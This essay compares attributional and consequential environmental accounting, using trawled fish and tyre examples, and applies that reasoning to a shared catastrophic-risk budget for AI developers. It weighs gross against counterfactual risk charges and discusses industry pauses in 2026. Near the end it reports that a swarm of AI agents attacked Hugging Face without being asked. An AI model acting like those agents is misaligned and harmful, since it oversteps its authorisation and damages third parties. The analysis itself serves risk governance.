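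Some responsibilities also exist before there is any decision to make. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called these role responsibilities. Brander and colleagues give the example of parents, who owe their children continuing care, and suggest that a producer may have a similar role as steward of its supply chain. That suggestion is open to dispute. Parents have duties to their own children that they don't have to others, but it is less obvious that a bakery owes more to the wheat fields that supply it than to the fields next to them.

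### Rules and outcomes in ethics

Tomas Ekvall and others noted in 2005 that the two kinds of assessment resemble two families of ethical theory. Deontological theories judge an action by whether it follows a rule. Kant's best-known rule forbids treating people merely as a means, which rules out harming an innocent person even if that would make everyone else happier. Consequentialist theories judge an action by its outcome, counting everyone's interests equally. Similarly, the 2011 definitions of LCA use a normative rule to set the boundary of an attributional study and an expected change to set the boundary of a consequential one.

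The parallel helps explain why critics of each method think it misses something obvious. Voiron and Puumala (2025) describe a familiar problem in climate ethics. If one person's emissions make no difference to the climate, consequentialism gives no reason to object to them, and if the activity is otherwise pleasant, it would even be wrong to give it up. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, raises the same problem for a shopper at a supermarket that buys from factory farms. It seems wrong to support the farms, yet her purchase may not contribute to any harm. Rule-based theories have the opposite weakness, because a person can follow the rule without making the world better. Similarly, under attributional assessment, a company can reduce the harm in its own account by moving it into someone else's.

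The resemblance to Kant's ethics is limited, because Kant argued that every rational person has to accept his rule, and nobody has a comparable argument for dividing a refinery's emissions by mass rather than by price. Rule consequentialism is an intermediate theory, on which people should follow whichever rules have the best results. Brander and colleagues mention it but treat it as a less pure form of consequentialism, because the best rules may let people favour their own interests, as Adam Smith's butcher and baker do.

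For environmental accounting, this impure theory looks more useful than either pure theory. It could justify making every company look after its own supply chain because companies know their own suppliers and the chains together cover most of the harm. Someone who shares Weidema's view that only outcomes matter could accept shares for those reasons, and drop them wherever they made outcomes worse.

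### The trawled fish

Weidema and colleagues discuss a food company that uses wild fish caught by bottom trawling, in which boats drag heavy nets along the seabed. Brander and colleagues use the same example to argue that the company needs both accounts. If it stopped buying the fish, others might buy them instead, so its purchases may cause no trawling. Yet most people would feel that a company that sells trawled fish has some responsibility for the trawling.

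They propose two steps for the company. It first uses an attributional account to determine the harm it has to manage and to set a target. The account includes the trawling behind the fish it buys, and the target might be to halve that trawling in two years. A more ambitious company could estimate how much trawling the fishing ground can sustain and work out its own share of that amount. In the second step, the company uses a consequential assessment to check each action it is considering, because an action that improves its account may not reduce the harm to the seabed.

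Suppose, with invented figures, that the company buys 1,000 tonnes of fish a year from boats that scrape two hectares of seabed for every tonne they catch. Its account is 2,000 hectares and its target is 1,000 hectares. The whole fishery lands 100,000 tonnes and scrapes 200,000 hectares. Gentler gear would scrape 0.8 hectares per tonne.

| The company's choice | Its own account (hectares) | Whole fishery (hectares) |
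|---|---|---|
| Buy as before | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Switch to farmed fish | 0 | 200,000 |
| Buy from boats that already use gentler gear | 800 | 200,000 |
| Persuade its present suppliers to fit gentler gear | 800 | 198,800 |

All three changes meet the target. Farmed fish costs only slightly more and removes all trawling from the company's account, but other food companies buy the cheap wild fish and the boats go out as often as before. (Fish farming also has burdens, which the table leaves out.) Buying from boats that already use gentler gear has the same drawback, since those boats' former customers have to buy elsewhere. Only the last option protects any seabed, and Brander and colleagues have their company choose it.

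The table assumes that other buyers take all of the fish, as they would if a quota fixed the catch. Without a quota, the price would fall a little and the boats would fish a little less. With a supply elasticity of 0.5 and a demand elasticity of 1, the switch to farmed fish would reduce the catch by about 333 tonnes and save about 670 hectares. Persuading the suppliers to change their gear would still save more, 1,200 hectares, unless they were going to change it anyway.

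Persuading the suppliers is also an action with consequences, so a consequential study of that option would have recommended it too, as a defender of Weidema's position could point out. But the company first has to think of the option, and the attributional account gives it a reason to look at its own suppliers. Weidema and colleagues would have the company look for the cheapest improvement anywhere, and it might find a better one in a different industry or never look.

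### Objections to the two-step proposal

A company's attributional share may include things it cannot change and leave out things it can. As a partial solution, Brander and colleagues suggest screening the account to exclude whatever the company cannot influence. They cite the GHG Protocol's standard for value-chain emissions, under which companies should prioritise activities they have the potential to influence.

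Prioritising is better than excluding, because the accounts can still add up if the company keeps the trawling in its account but works on something else first. If every company removed what it cannot influence, some of the harm might end up in nobody's account. The shares would then no longer add up to the total, which was the reason for using them.

Screening also does not address improvements outside the account. In 2017, Ekvall asked Brander and colleagues how a company should choose between an action that reduces its own share of emissions and one that leaves its share unchanged but reduces total emissions by more. For example, cold-water detergents, fuel-saving tyres and video-meeting equipment can all cut emissions outside their manufacturers' accounts.

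Brander and colleagues suggest reporting a gross figure, which is the attributional inventory, alongside a net figure, which adjusts the inventory for changes elsewhere. A tyre company with an inventory of 100,000 tonnes, for example, could refit its factory and cut its own emissions by 5,000 tonnes, or launch a tyre that cuts drivers' emissions by 20,000 tonnes and leaves the company's inventory unchanged.

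| | Gross (tonnes CO2e) | Net (tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the factory | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| Launch the new tyre | 100,000 | 80,000 |

With only the gross figure, the company would get no credit for the better option. Reporting both figures would encourage it to launch the tyre without requiring it to. But the net figure combines a share of emissions with a change in emissions, so it measures neither. A carmaker that fits the tyres might also subtract the same 20,000 tonnes, which would make the sum of the net figures too low. Brander and Wylie criticised British reporting guidelines for mixing credits with actual emissions, and Brander and colleagues now cite a later edition as an example of gross and net reporting. Reporting both is defensible only if the gross figure stays separate and the company measures its target against that figure.

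Another gap in the proposal is that it requires the consequential check only for actions that a company takes to reduce the impacts in its account. If the food company opened a chain of restaurants to make money, the proposal would not require it to assess the effects, however large they were. Weidema and colleagues would require that assessment, and they seem right. A company could close the gap fairly simply by running the same check on every major decision.

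### What the letters of 2019 settled

Weidema, Pizzol and colleagues (2019) replied in *Social responsibility is always consequential* that Brander and colleagues had not directly challenged their central conclusion. Brander's group answered in *Attributional and consequential methods are both necessary for managing responsibility* (2019) that managing responsibility involves more than making decisions, because a company must also establish what it is responsible for and set targets.

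The rebuttal is partly right. A regulator, or a body that divides a carbon budget, needs attributional accounts because it needs a total. This does not show that a single company acts irresponsibly if it assesses the consequences of all its decisions and never calculates its share. But no company can assess everything it might do, and companies that share a limit need to know when they have used up their part of it, so calculating shares is more than optional for them.

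The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Brander and colleagues say that only consequential methods are suitable for choosing between actions, and that analysts often misuse attributional ones for this. Whether a company has a special duty towards its own chain remains in dispute, and neither kind of assessment can settle that.

### Two accounts in practice

In *Responses to GHG Protocol Scope 2 Public Consultation*, Brander (2026) applies the distinction to purchased electricity. He supports a separate measure of what companies' electricity projects change, and he argues that the market-based figure does not belong in an inventory of a company's value chain. A company can have a contract for power from a coal plant, buy certificates from a wind farm and report zero emissions. A company that helps to finance a new plant through a long-term contract can also report zero. The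 figure therefore measures neither the company's share of emissions nor its effect on them. He thinks hourly matching could make matters worse because more people would believe the figure.

Even a purely attributional inventory needs a rule that people accept, and Brander mentions a case where it is difficult to agree on one. A government-owned company built much of Scotland's hydropower between 1940 and 1990, and taxpayers effectively underwrote the investment. Private companies now run most of the dams. It is unclear whether all consumers should share the credit for the clean electricity or individual companies may buy it for themselves.

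ISO 14067, ISO's 2018 standard for the carbon footprints of products, does not state whether its method is attributional or consequential. Brander and colleagues asked ISO to clarify this at the review due in 2023. They also found that most countries based their Paris Agreement pledges on inventories of emissions within their own borders, and were not required to assess the wider consequences of the measures they took to meet those pledges. A country could meet its target by closing an aluminium smelter and importing the metal from a dirtier one abroad, much as the food company could meet its target by switching to farmed fish.

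## Charging AI developers against a shared risk limit

A food company that stops buying trawled fish may not reduce damage to the seabed, because other buyers can take the fish. Likewise, an AI developer that withdraws its riskiest systems may not make the world safer if rivals take over its customers. To limit the combined risk, a government would need a shared risk budget, which is an upper limit on the catastrophic risk that all AI developers together may impose in a given period. It would also need a rule for deciding how much of that budget each developer uses.

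### Existing limits on risk

Other industries already set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Both industries set their limits per unit of activity, so twice as many plants are allowed to impose twice as much risk, whereas a shared budget would stay the same however many developers there were.

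American regulators have pooled several risks under one limit, though only for a single activity, rocket launches. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that they used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total allowed risk about the same.

Frontier AI companies instead mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which they add safeguards. They often choose their own risk tolerances, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them on whether outsiders could verify those tolerances, and every company got less than 25 per cent.

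The phrase "risk budget" already has a narrower use. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) uses it for the total risk that one developer may allocate across its models' capabilities. A developer that concentrates on coding, for example, might set aside more of its budget for cyberattacks. *CENTRY* (2026) divides a budget among the components of a single AI system and defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period.

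Most proposed limits that apply across companies cap activity rather than risk. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap their total production of computing power and robots and sell tradable permits to companies. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes an annual cap on the computation that companies use to run AI for consumers, mainly to encourage efficiency. Computation is much easier to check than risk, but under either scheme a careful developer would need as many permits as a reckless one that used the same amount of computation.

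Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, comes closer to charging for risk itself. He proposes that governments insure AI developers against catastrophes too large for private insurers. Every developer would pay a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk it imposes, and the fee would discourage that risk without capping it.

None of these proposals sets a limit on all developers' combined catastrophic risk and then divides that limit among them. The charges, the worked example and the two-step rule below therefore have no published source. They extend the reasoning of life-cycle assessment to a new case, and their numbers are invented.

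### Gross and counterfactual charges

A gross charge covers all the risk that a developer's own systems carry, whatever its rivals would have done. A counterfactual charge is a difference:

counterfactual charge = total risk with the developer − total risk without it

Both are in percentage points of risk per year. A regulator could deduct them from an allowance or multiply them by a price.

| AI risk | Life-cycle assessment |
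|---|---|
| Shared risk budget | Carbon budget or carrying capacity |
| Gross charge | Attributional share |
| Counterfactual charge | Consequential result |
| Rivals' risk that a developer prevents by serving their customers | Credit for displaced products |

A gross charge still has to leave out risks that AI did not create. Criminals attacked hospitals' computers long before language models existed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore estimates the risk of each scenario first without language models and then with them. The gross charge for cyberattacks would cover the increase between the two estimates, including attacks that a rival's model could have assisted equally well. When the danger is that humans lose control of an AI system, there is no earlier risk to subtract.

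Such an increase is called marginal risk, and its size depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a pre-AI baseline, a world without modern AI (such as one with only the technology of 2023), with a post-AI baseline, a world that includes the most dangerous models already available. The pre-AI baseline suits a gross charge. A charge based on the post-AI baseline is closer to a counterfactual charge because it subtracts what rivals' models already make possible, but it does not account for what rivals would do next if the developer left.

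Several companies already reason in this second way. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, read the safety frameworks of thirteen organisations and found that at least six referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. In practice, a company might weaken its own safeguards once a competitor had released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 attached conditions to this. The company had to confirm the competitor's release rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. (These conditions may not last. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging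 Face breach*.)

The argument for such clauses is that releasing a model adds little risk if it only offers abilities people can already get cheaply elsewhere, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) puts it. But under Meta's 2025 framework, a model counted as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, two models that could each enable the same attack would both escape the category, just as none of the ten rock-throwers counted as breaking the window. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the test in practice.

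### Three developers and a limit of 1 per cent

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each have a 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe in any year, and the government has set a shared risk budget of 1 per cent. Each developer's gross charge is 1 point, so the charges total 3 points, three times the budget.

Suppose that if any one of them left, the other two would absorb 90 per cent of its activity, at the same risk per unit of activity. Alder's exit would remove 1 point of risk and add 0.9 elsewhere, so Alder's counterfactual charge is 0.1 points. Birch and Cedar are charged the same, so the charges sum to 0.3 points. The three seem to be well within the budget, even though their combined risk is three times as large as it allows.

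If the developers leave one after another, their exits account for the missing 2.7 points. Alder's exit lowers the total from 3 to 2.9 points. Birch has grown in the meantime, and its exit lowers the total to 2.755. When Cedar leaves, no developer remains to replace it, so the total falls from 2.755 to zero.

A developer's exit could also lead its rivals to take less risk. If developers are cutting corners because they are racing one another, those that remain might test their systems for longer. Suppose Alder's departure led Birch and Cedar to reduce their risk from 1 point each to 0.75. The total would fall from 3 points to 1.5, so Alder's counterfactual charge would be 1.5 points, more than the 1 point of risk its own systems carry.

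| | Risk after one exit (points) | Charge per developer | Sum of charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross charge | – | 1 | 3 |
| Counterfactual charge, rivals replace 90 per cent | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Counterfactual charge, the race eases | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The developers carry the same risk in all three rows. The last two rows differ only in the assumption about rivals, and changing that assumption multiplies the charge by fifteen.

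A reader made a similar calculation in a comment on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post attacks the idea of marginal risk and argues that, because there are only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be at most three to ten times smaller than the total. The reader imagined three developers, each with an 80 per cent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to build one would decide the outcome, and its system would have only a 10 per cent chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is then about 89 per cent. With two developers it would be about 86 per cent, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points.

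The post's author agreed that the original estimate was naive. The example is an even better argument against counterfactual charges than the post itself, because the three counterfactual charges sum to less than 9 points when the danger is 89. Gross charges would be about 30 points each and sum to exactly the danger, because only one developer can be first.

### A developer with a negative charge

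Suppose instead that Cedar is much more careful than the others and carries a risk of 0.2 points for the same amount of activity. If it left, Alder and Birch would take on 90 per cent of that activity at their higher risk, adding 0.9 points. Cedar's counterfactual charge is therefore 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 points.

This figure correctly estimates what Cedar's exit would do, and a government should want to know it. It is misleading only when added to other figures. If Alder and Birch would replace each other as before, and Cedar would not expand, their charges are 0.1 points each and the three charges sum to −0.5. That total implies that the industry reduces risk, when the three developers actually impose 2.2 points of it, more than twice the budget.

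If Cedar could sell its 0.7 points as an offset, a fourth developer could buy them and start a business that added 0.7 points of risk. The total of the charges might stay the same, but the actual risk would rise to 2.9 points. Cedar's 0.7 points, like the credit behind the ethanol's footprint of −1.35 tonnes, represent harm that never happened, so they cannot cancel real harm.

Developers can trade risk allowances without exceeding the limit if the total is fixed first. Each developer might receive an allowance of a third of a point, and Cedar could sell the 0.13 points it did not need. The allowances would still sum to 1. *AI Cap-and-Trade* distinguishes a pollution cap, which fixes total emissions, from a credit programme that only compares companies with a baseline and can issue unlimited credits.

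### Adding probabilities

Unlike tonnes of carbon dioxide, probabilities do not add up exactly. If three developers each carried an independent 30 per cent annual risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7 per cent. Adding the three risks gives 90 per cent because it counts years with two or three catastrophes more than once. If each risk were 1 per cent, the error would be tiny, since the exact total would be 2.97 per cent rather than 3.

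A regulator can remove the error by charging for hazard rates. If p is the probability of a catastrophe within a year, and the danger is constant over the year, the hazard rate is

h = −ln(1 − p)

A risk of 30 per cent converts to a hazard rate of 0.357. Three such rates sum to 1.07, which converts back to a risk of 1 − e^(−1.07), again 65.7 per cent. Because independent hazard rates add exactly, they can serve as the unit for a shared risk limit, as tonnes do for a carbon budget.

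Independence is a strong assumption because, as *marginal risk is bs* concedes, AI developers use similar technology, so their risks are correlated. In an extreme case, all three developers might rely on one training method that has a 1 per cent chance of failing everywhere in the same year. The total risk is then 1 per cent, although the gross charges sum to 3 per cent. Counterfactual charges do worse, because they would all be zero. Even if nobody replaced Alder, its exit would prevent nothing, since Birch's and Cedar's systems would fail anyway.

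The sum of gross charges can overstate the chance of a catastrophe but cannot understate it, provided that every possible catastrophe appears in at least one developer's account. Overstating is the better error for a safety limit, though it could make the limit far stricter than the government intended. To correct it, the regulator would have to count the shared flaw once and divide that 1 point among the three developers.

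### Harm that several developers cause together

Some catastrophic risks may not be charged to any developer. Williams and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either allows alone. Suppose there is a 0.6 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe that needs both Alder's model and Birch's. If each company tests only its own model, neither finds the danger and neither is charged for it.

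A lawyer might apply the but-for test, which a model meets if the harm would not have occurred without it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* treats this test as the minimum a rule on causation should require. Both models meet it here, so each developer would be charged the full 0.6 points and the total would be twice the risk, as with the traffic and the paint factory.

The test can also leave nobody liable. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can correctly argue that the worker would have developed the cancer even without working in that owner's mine. Courts in some jurisdictions hold all the owners liable anyway, and Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar rulings.

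A regulator who wants the charges to sum to the total has to divide the joint risk by some rule. She might split the 0.6 points equally, or in proportion to each developer's other risks, or assign more to the company that could prevent the combination more cheaply. Measurement can't determine which rule to use, just as it can't determine how much of a smelter's smoke to attribute to the gold it produces.

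A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would instead hold frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what the responsible company can pay, on the model of the funds through which American insurers cover a failed competitor's policies. This would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. But the liability would apply only after a catastrophe, while a risk budget is meant to limit the risk beforehand.

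### A total that nobody can measure

A grid's total emissions are on record, so an auditor can check whether the customers' shares add up to that total. Nobody can observe the total catastrophic risk from AI, so the regulator can only add up estimates for each developer. If every estimate is ten times too low, the sum will be too.

The estimates are also very poor. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists the reasons: few past incidents, reliance on expert judgement, little understanding of why AI systems fail, and information that companies and governments hold separately. It recommends that, for now, numerical risk thresholds should inform decisions rather than determine them. Such poor estimates are a serious problem for any charge. It would be reckless to close a company because its estimated risk was 0.35 points and its allowance 0.33.

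The companies have done little to fill the gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that a framework should estimate the total risk to society, and finds that the leading laboratories' frameworks almost never deal with such questions. Once companies have to pay according to risk estimates, they will also want the estimates to be low. As a safeguard, Trout would survey experts, including the developers themselves, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers. Outside review is another safeguard. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, ask for external review of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

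A counterfactual charge requires more estimates than a gross charge. To calculate Alder's, the regulator needs the same absolute estimate of Alder's risk as for a gross charge, plus an estimate of Birch's and Cedar's risk and a forecast of what they would do without Alder. Defenders of marginal risk can argue that it is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, and Williams and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of it, agree. Testers can establish that a new model helps a novice more than last year's did without knowing how likely an attack is. This is a good argument for comparing models in a laboratory, but such comparisons don't provide the estimates needed for the counterfactual charge.

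### A few rivals that watch one another

The formula for the replacement rate assumes that each supplier is small relative to the market. With three to ten frontier developers, any one's exit would change the market, and the others' response would depend on which one left. A replacement rate measured after one company slowed down might not predict the rate for another.

Even for plain misuse, one model is unlikely to replace another completely. If Alder's model refuses to help a terrorist, the terrorist may not know that Birch's model would help, or may find it too hard to set up. Williams and colleagues expect accidental harms, such as those from bad medical advice, to grow with the number of people who use unsafe models, so a second unsafe model can add to the harm even when the first is freely available.

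A developer can also lower its counterfactual charge by making itself easier to replace. If Alder published its model's weights (the file of numbers that lets anyone run the model), rivals could take over all of its activity instead of 90 per cent. Its charge would then fall to zero without any reduction in risk, and publishing the weights might even increase the risk.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of a related problem. If companies are allowed to take into account the systems they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. If Birch and Alder each weaken their safeguards because they expect the other to do so, both forecasts come true, and both companies' counterfactual charges may be small.

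Small steps make this worse, because every release becomes part of the next one's baseline. *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of ten companies that each add 1 per cent in a month, for a total of 10 per cent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. For example, if each release is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, the twelfth could be about three times as risky as the starting point.

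### A two-step rule

Brander and colleagues propose setting targets from shares and testing actions by their consequences. Their proposal can be adapted to AI developers with one addition.

1. The regulator divides the shared risk budget into allowances and compares each developer's gross charge with its allowance.
2. Before a major decision, such as a release, a pause or a change of safeguards, the developer estimates how the decision would change total risk. The regulator can use the estimate to refuse the decision, permit it or attach conditions, but never to lower the gross charge.

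In the earlier case, each of the three developers carries 1 point and has an allowance of a third of a point. Alder needs to cut its charge by two-thirds and has several ways to do it.

| Alder's choice | Alder's gross charge (points) | Total risk (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 1 | 3 |
| Leave, with 90 per cent replaced | 0 | 2.9 |
| Add better safeguards and keep its customers | 0.3 | 2.3 |
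| Add the safeguards and give them to Birch and Cedar, which adopt them | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Leaving gives Alder the lowest charge but achieves almost nothing. The last two options look the same in Alder's own account, though only the last brings the industry within the budget.

The test also catches decisions that add little to a developer's own charge. Alder might plan a launch that would add 0.02 points to its charge but frighten Birch and Cedar into skipping tests, adding 0.25 points to each of theirs. The regulator could make Alder wait. If Birch and Cedar skipped the tests anyway, she would still charge them for the risk, since skipping them was their decision.

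Some decisions also need a longer forecast. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall published weights. A favourable result on the day of release is therefore weak support for publishing weights.

The original proposal allowed a net figure beside the gross one. The ban on lowering the charge is new, and it is added because a net figure here would be based on a guess about what rivals would have done, and a company would be comparing that figure with a limit on catastrophic risk.

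### When the careful developer leaves

Gross charging may increase total risk by driving out the safest company. Suppose Cedar carries 0.2 points of risk and its two rivals carry 1 point each, for a total of 2.2. If Cedar leaves because of the charge or the cost of complying with the rule, its rivals take over and the total rises to 2.9. The policy would then have added 0.7 points of risk, even if every figure in the accounts were correct.

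Anthropic makes an argument of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that governs its safeguards. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this commitment because of what Anthropic calls "a collective action problem". It argues that if one responsible developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

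The objection is strong against a promise that one company makes alone, but weaker against a charge that applies to every developer. Cedar would pay a fifth of what Alder pays for the same amount of activity, so the charge gives Cedar an advantage over its rivals. More importantly, Alder and Birch could not take over Cedar's customers at the old level of risk, because the additional 0.9 points would count against their own allowances. If the regulator enforces the limit, a developer's exit cannot push the total above it. The figure of −0.7 applies when no limit is enforced.

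That reply fails if Alder and Birch are in a country that ignores the limit. Their combined risk would be twice the limit before Cedar did anything, and a strict regulator would have to close Cedar even though that would raise the risk. She should instead use the second step, which lets her permit Cedar to continue because its exit would do harm. She would still record Cedar's 0.2 points and report a total risk of 2.2 points against a limit of 1, which would keep both the breach and the need for an agreement with the other country visible. Anthropic's 2025 policy included a similar commitment for a company in Cedar's position. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to act.

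She could also help Cedar directly, by giving it money or a larger allowance taken from the others' shares. Trout suggests using the fees to support safety research, with public funds added to developers' own contributions. She could do any of this without understating the risk from Cedar's systems.

Every developer will want to be treated as Cedar, however, and each has reasons to think well of its own safeguards and badly of its rivals'. The regulator can at least work out what a company would have to prove. If rivals replace a fraction r of a developer's activity, its exit raises total risk only if

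r × rivals' risk for the same activity > the developer's own risk

Cedar's risk is 0.2 points and its rivals' is 1, so its break-even replacement rate is 20 per cent. A developer at 0.9 points, only slightly safer than its rivals, would have to show that its departure would shift more than 90 per cent of its activity to them and would not make the race less intense.

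## What rivals would do if one AI developer held back

Cedar's exit would raise total risk only if its rivals took over more than 20 per cent of its activity. For real developers, that replacement rate is a guess. The elasticities for used bottles were old, but they came from a market with many transactions. A regulator of frontier AI would have to estimate the rate from theory and a few recent events.

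### Replacement, delay and matching

If a developer closed, other companies would buy its chips, hire its engineers and sign up its customers. If they put all of this to the same use, the replacement rate would be 100 per cent and the closure would change nothing. The rate would be lower if some customers found the rival products worse and did without, or if some engineers left the industry.

Rivals may also replace a withheld model completely, but after a delay. Suppose a company decides never to release a model that would have imposed 1 point of risk a year, and a competitor releases an equivalent four months after the model would have come out. The decision avoids a third of a point of risk in the first year and none after that. The replacement rate is therefore 67 per cent if a regulator counts only the first year, and 89 per cent if it counts the first three.

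Or rivals may hold back too, as Birch and Cedar did when Alder's exit eased the race. The replacement rate is then in effect negative, as some displacement rates for recycled aluminium were. If rivals' systems carry the same risk for the same activity, the charge follows directly from the rate r:

counterfactual charge = gross charge × (1 − r)

For a developer with a gross charge of 1 point, the models give very different results.

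| What rivals do | Replacement rate | Counterfactual charge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Take over everything at once | 100% | 0 |
| Take over 60 per cent | 60% | 0.4 |
| Take over everything after four months (first year only) | 67% | 0.33 |
| Hold back too, cutting their own risk by half a point | −50% | 1.5 |

The gaps between developers give some evidence of how long the delay would be. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American developers are usually a few months apart at most and usually lead Chinese models by no more than six to twelve months.

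These gaps show how far followers trail a leader that keeps going. They don't show when the followers would arrive if the leader stopped, because followers can learn from what a leader publishes and sells. Treating the four-month gap as a replacement time is a mistake much like using a grid's average emissions to predict the effect of a new load. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "accelerates the field". If so, a leader that held back would also slow its followers, and the delay would be longer than the gap.

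Amodei also describes how rivals might come to match a company's restraint. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and argues that a company run this way could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. In the terms used here, he is claiming a negative counterfactual charge. The charge would be negative because Anthropic made its rivals safer, not because it kept customers away from riskier rivals, as Cedar did.

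The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also races on capability, which induces others to do the same. He considers even Anthropic's safety standard badly inadequate, so he thinks spreading its practices is not worth the added racing. He also doubts the recruits' testimony a little, because candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, and this could mislead other companies about what matters to recruits. Amodei's account plausibly describes how one practice spreads, but it gives no way to compare the risk this removes with the risk that faster competition adds. That comparison determines whether Anthropic's charge is positive or negative.

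### When chips are scarce

A shortage of chips or electricity makes rivals more likely to replace all the computing that one AI developer gives up. An AI developer supplies AI services but buys chips, and if chip factories already make all they can, one buyer's withdrawal does not reduce their output. The price falls slightly and other developers buy the chips instead. The world does as much computing as before, just as a shopper who gave up milk under the old European quotas did not change how much milk farms produced.

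If chips were plentiful, rivals would expand only enough to serve the customers who switched to them from the departed developer, and some customers would do without. If chips were scarce, there would already be unmet demand for them, so rivals would use the freed chips even if none of those customers switched.

Computing capacity seems to be short. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was straining its computing capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company that turns away paying customers would presumably find a use for any chips that a rival gave up.

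But rivals can use a developer's chips only if the developer gives them up, and one that pauses a training run can keep its chips for tests or monitoring. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. If that applied to everything the company did, chips that used to complete 120 tasks would complete 100, and the rest of their capacity would go to monitoring rather than become available for rivals to rent. A developer can also keep its staff. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that when Anthropic delayed its next model in November, it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The delay therefore did not release those employees to competitors.

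So scarcity has opposite effects on two kinds of restraint. If a developer closes or sells its capacity, replacement is close to complete. If it keeps its chips in use for safety work, its rivals may not have enough spare chips to serve the customers it turns away. This holds only until chip production catches up with demand, and only if rivals would not drop less profitable work to make room. Electricity is similar, since nobody can move a data centre's power connection to another city, but another company can rent the building. A regulator estimating the replacement rate could start by asking who will use the chips, which is easier to check than what a rival's managers would have decided.

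### The pauses of 2026

Several developers slowed down in the second half of 2026. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

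That same month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

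Anthropic committed only to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match that commitment. According to Siddiqui, Altman had already told staff at a meeting about the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories.

On 30 November Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI reported that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities.

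A shared scare could explain this sequence more simply than one company's restraint prompting another's, because it can slow several companies at once even if none of them responds to the others. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to, and Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Anthropic said that no incident of its own had prompted its delay, but this does not show that OpenAI's pause prompted it. The one commitment that Altman clearly matched gives outsiders access to a company, which does not by itself slow training.

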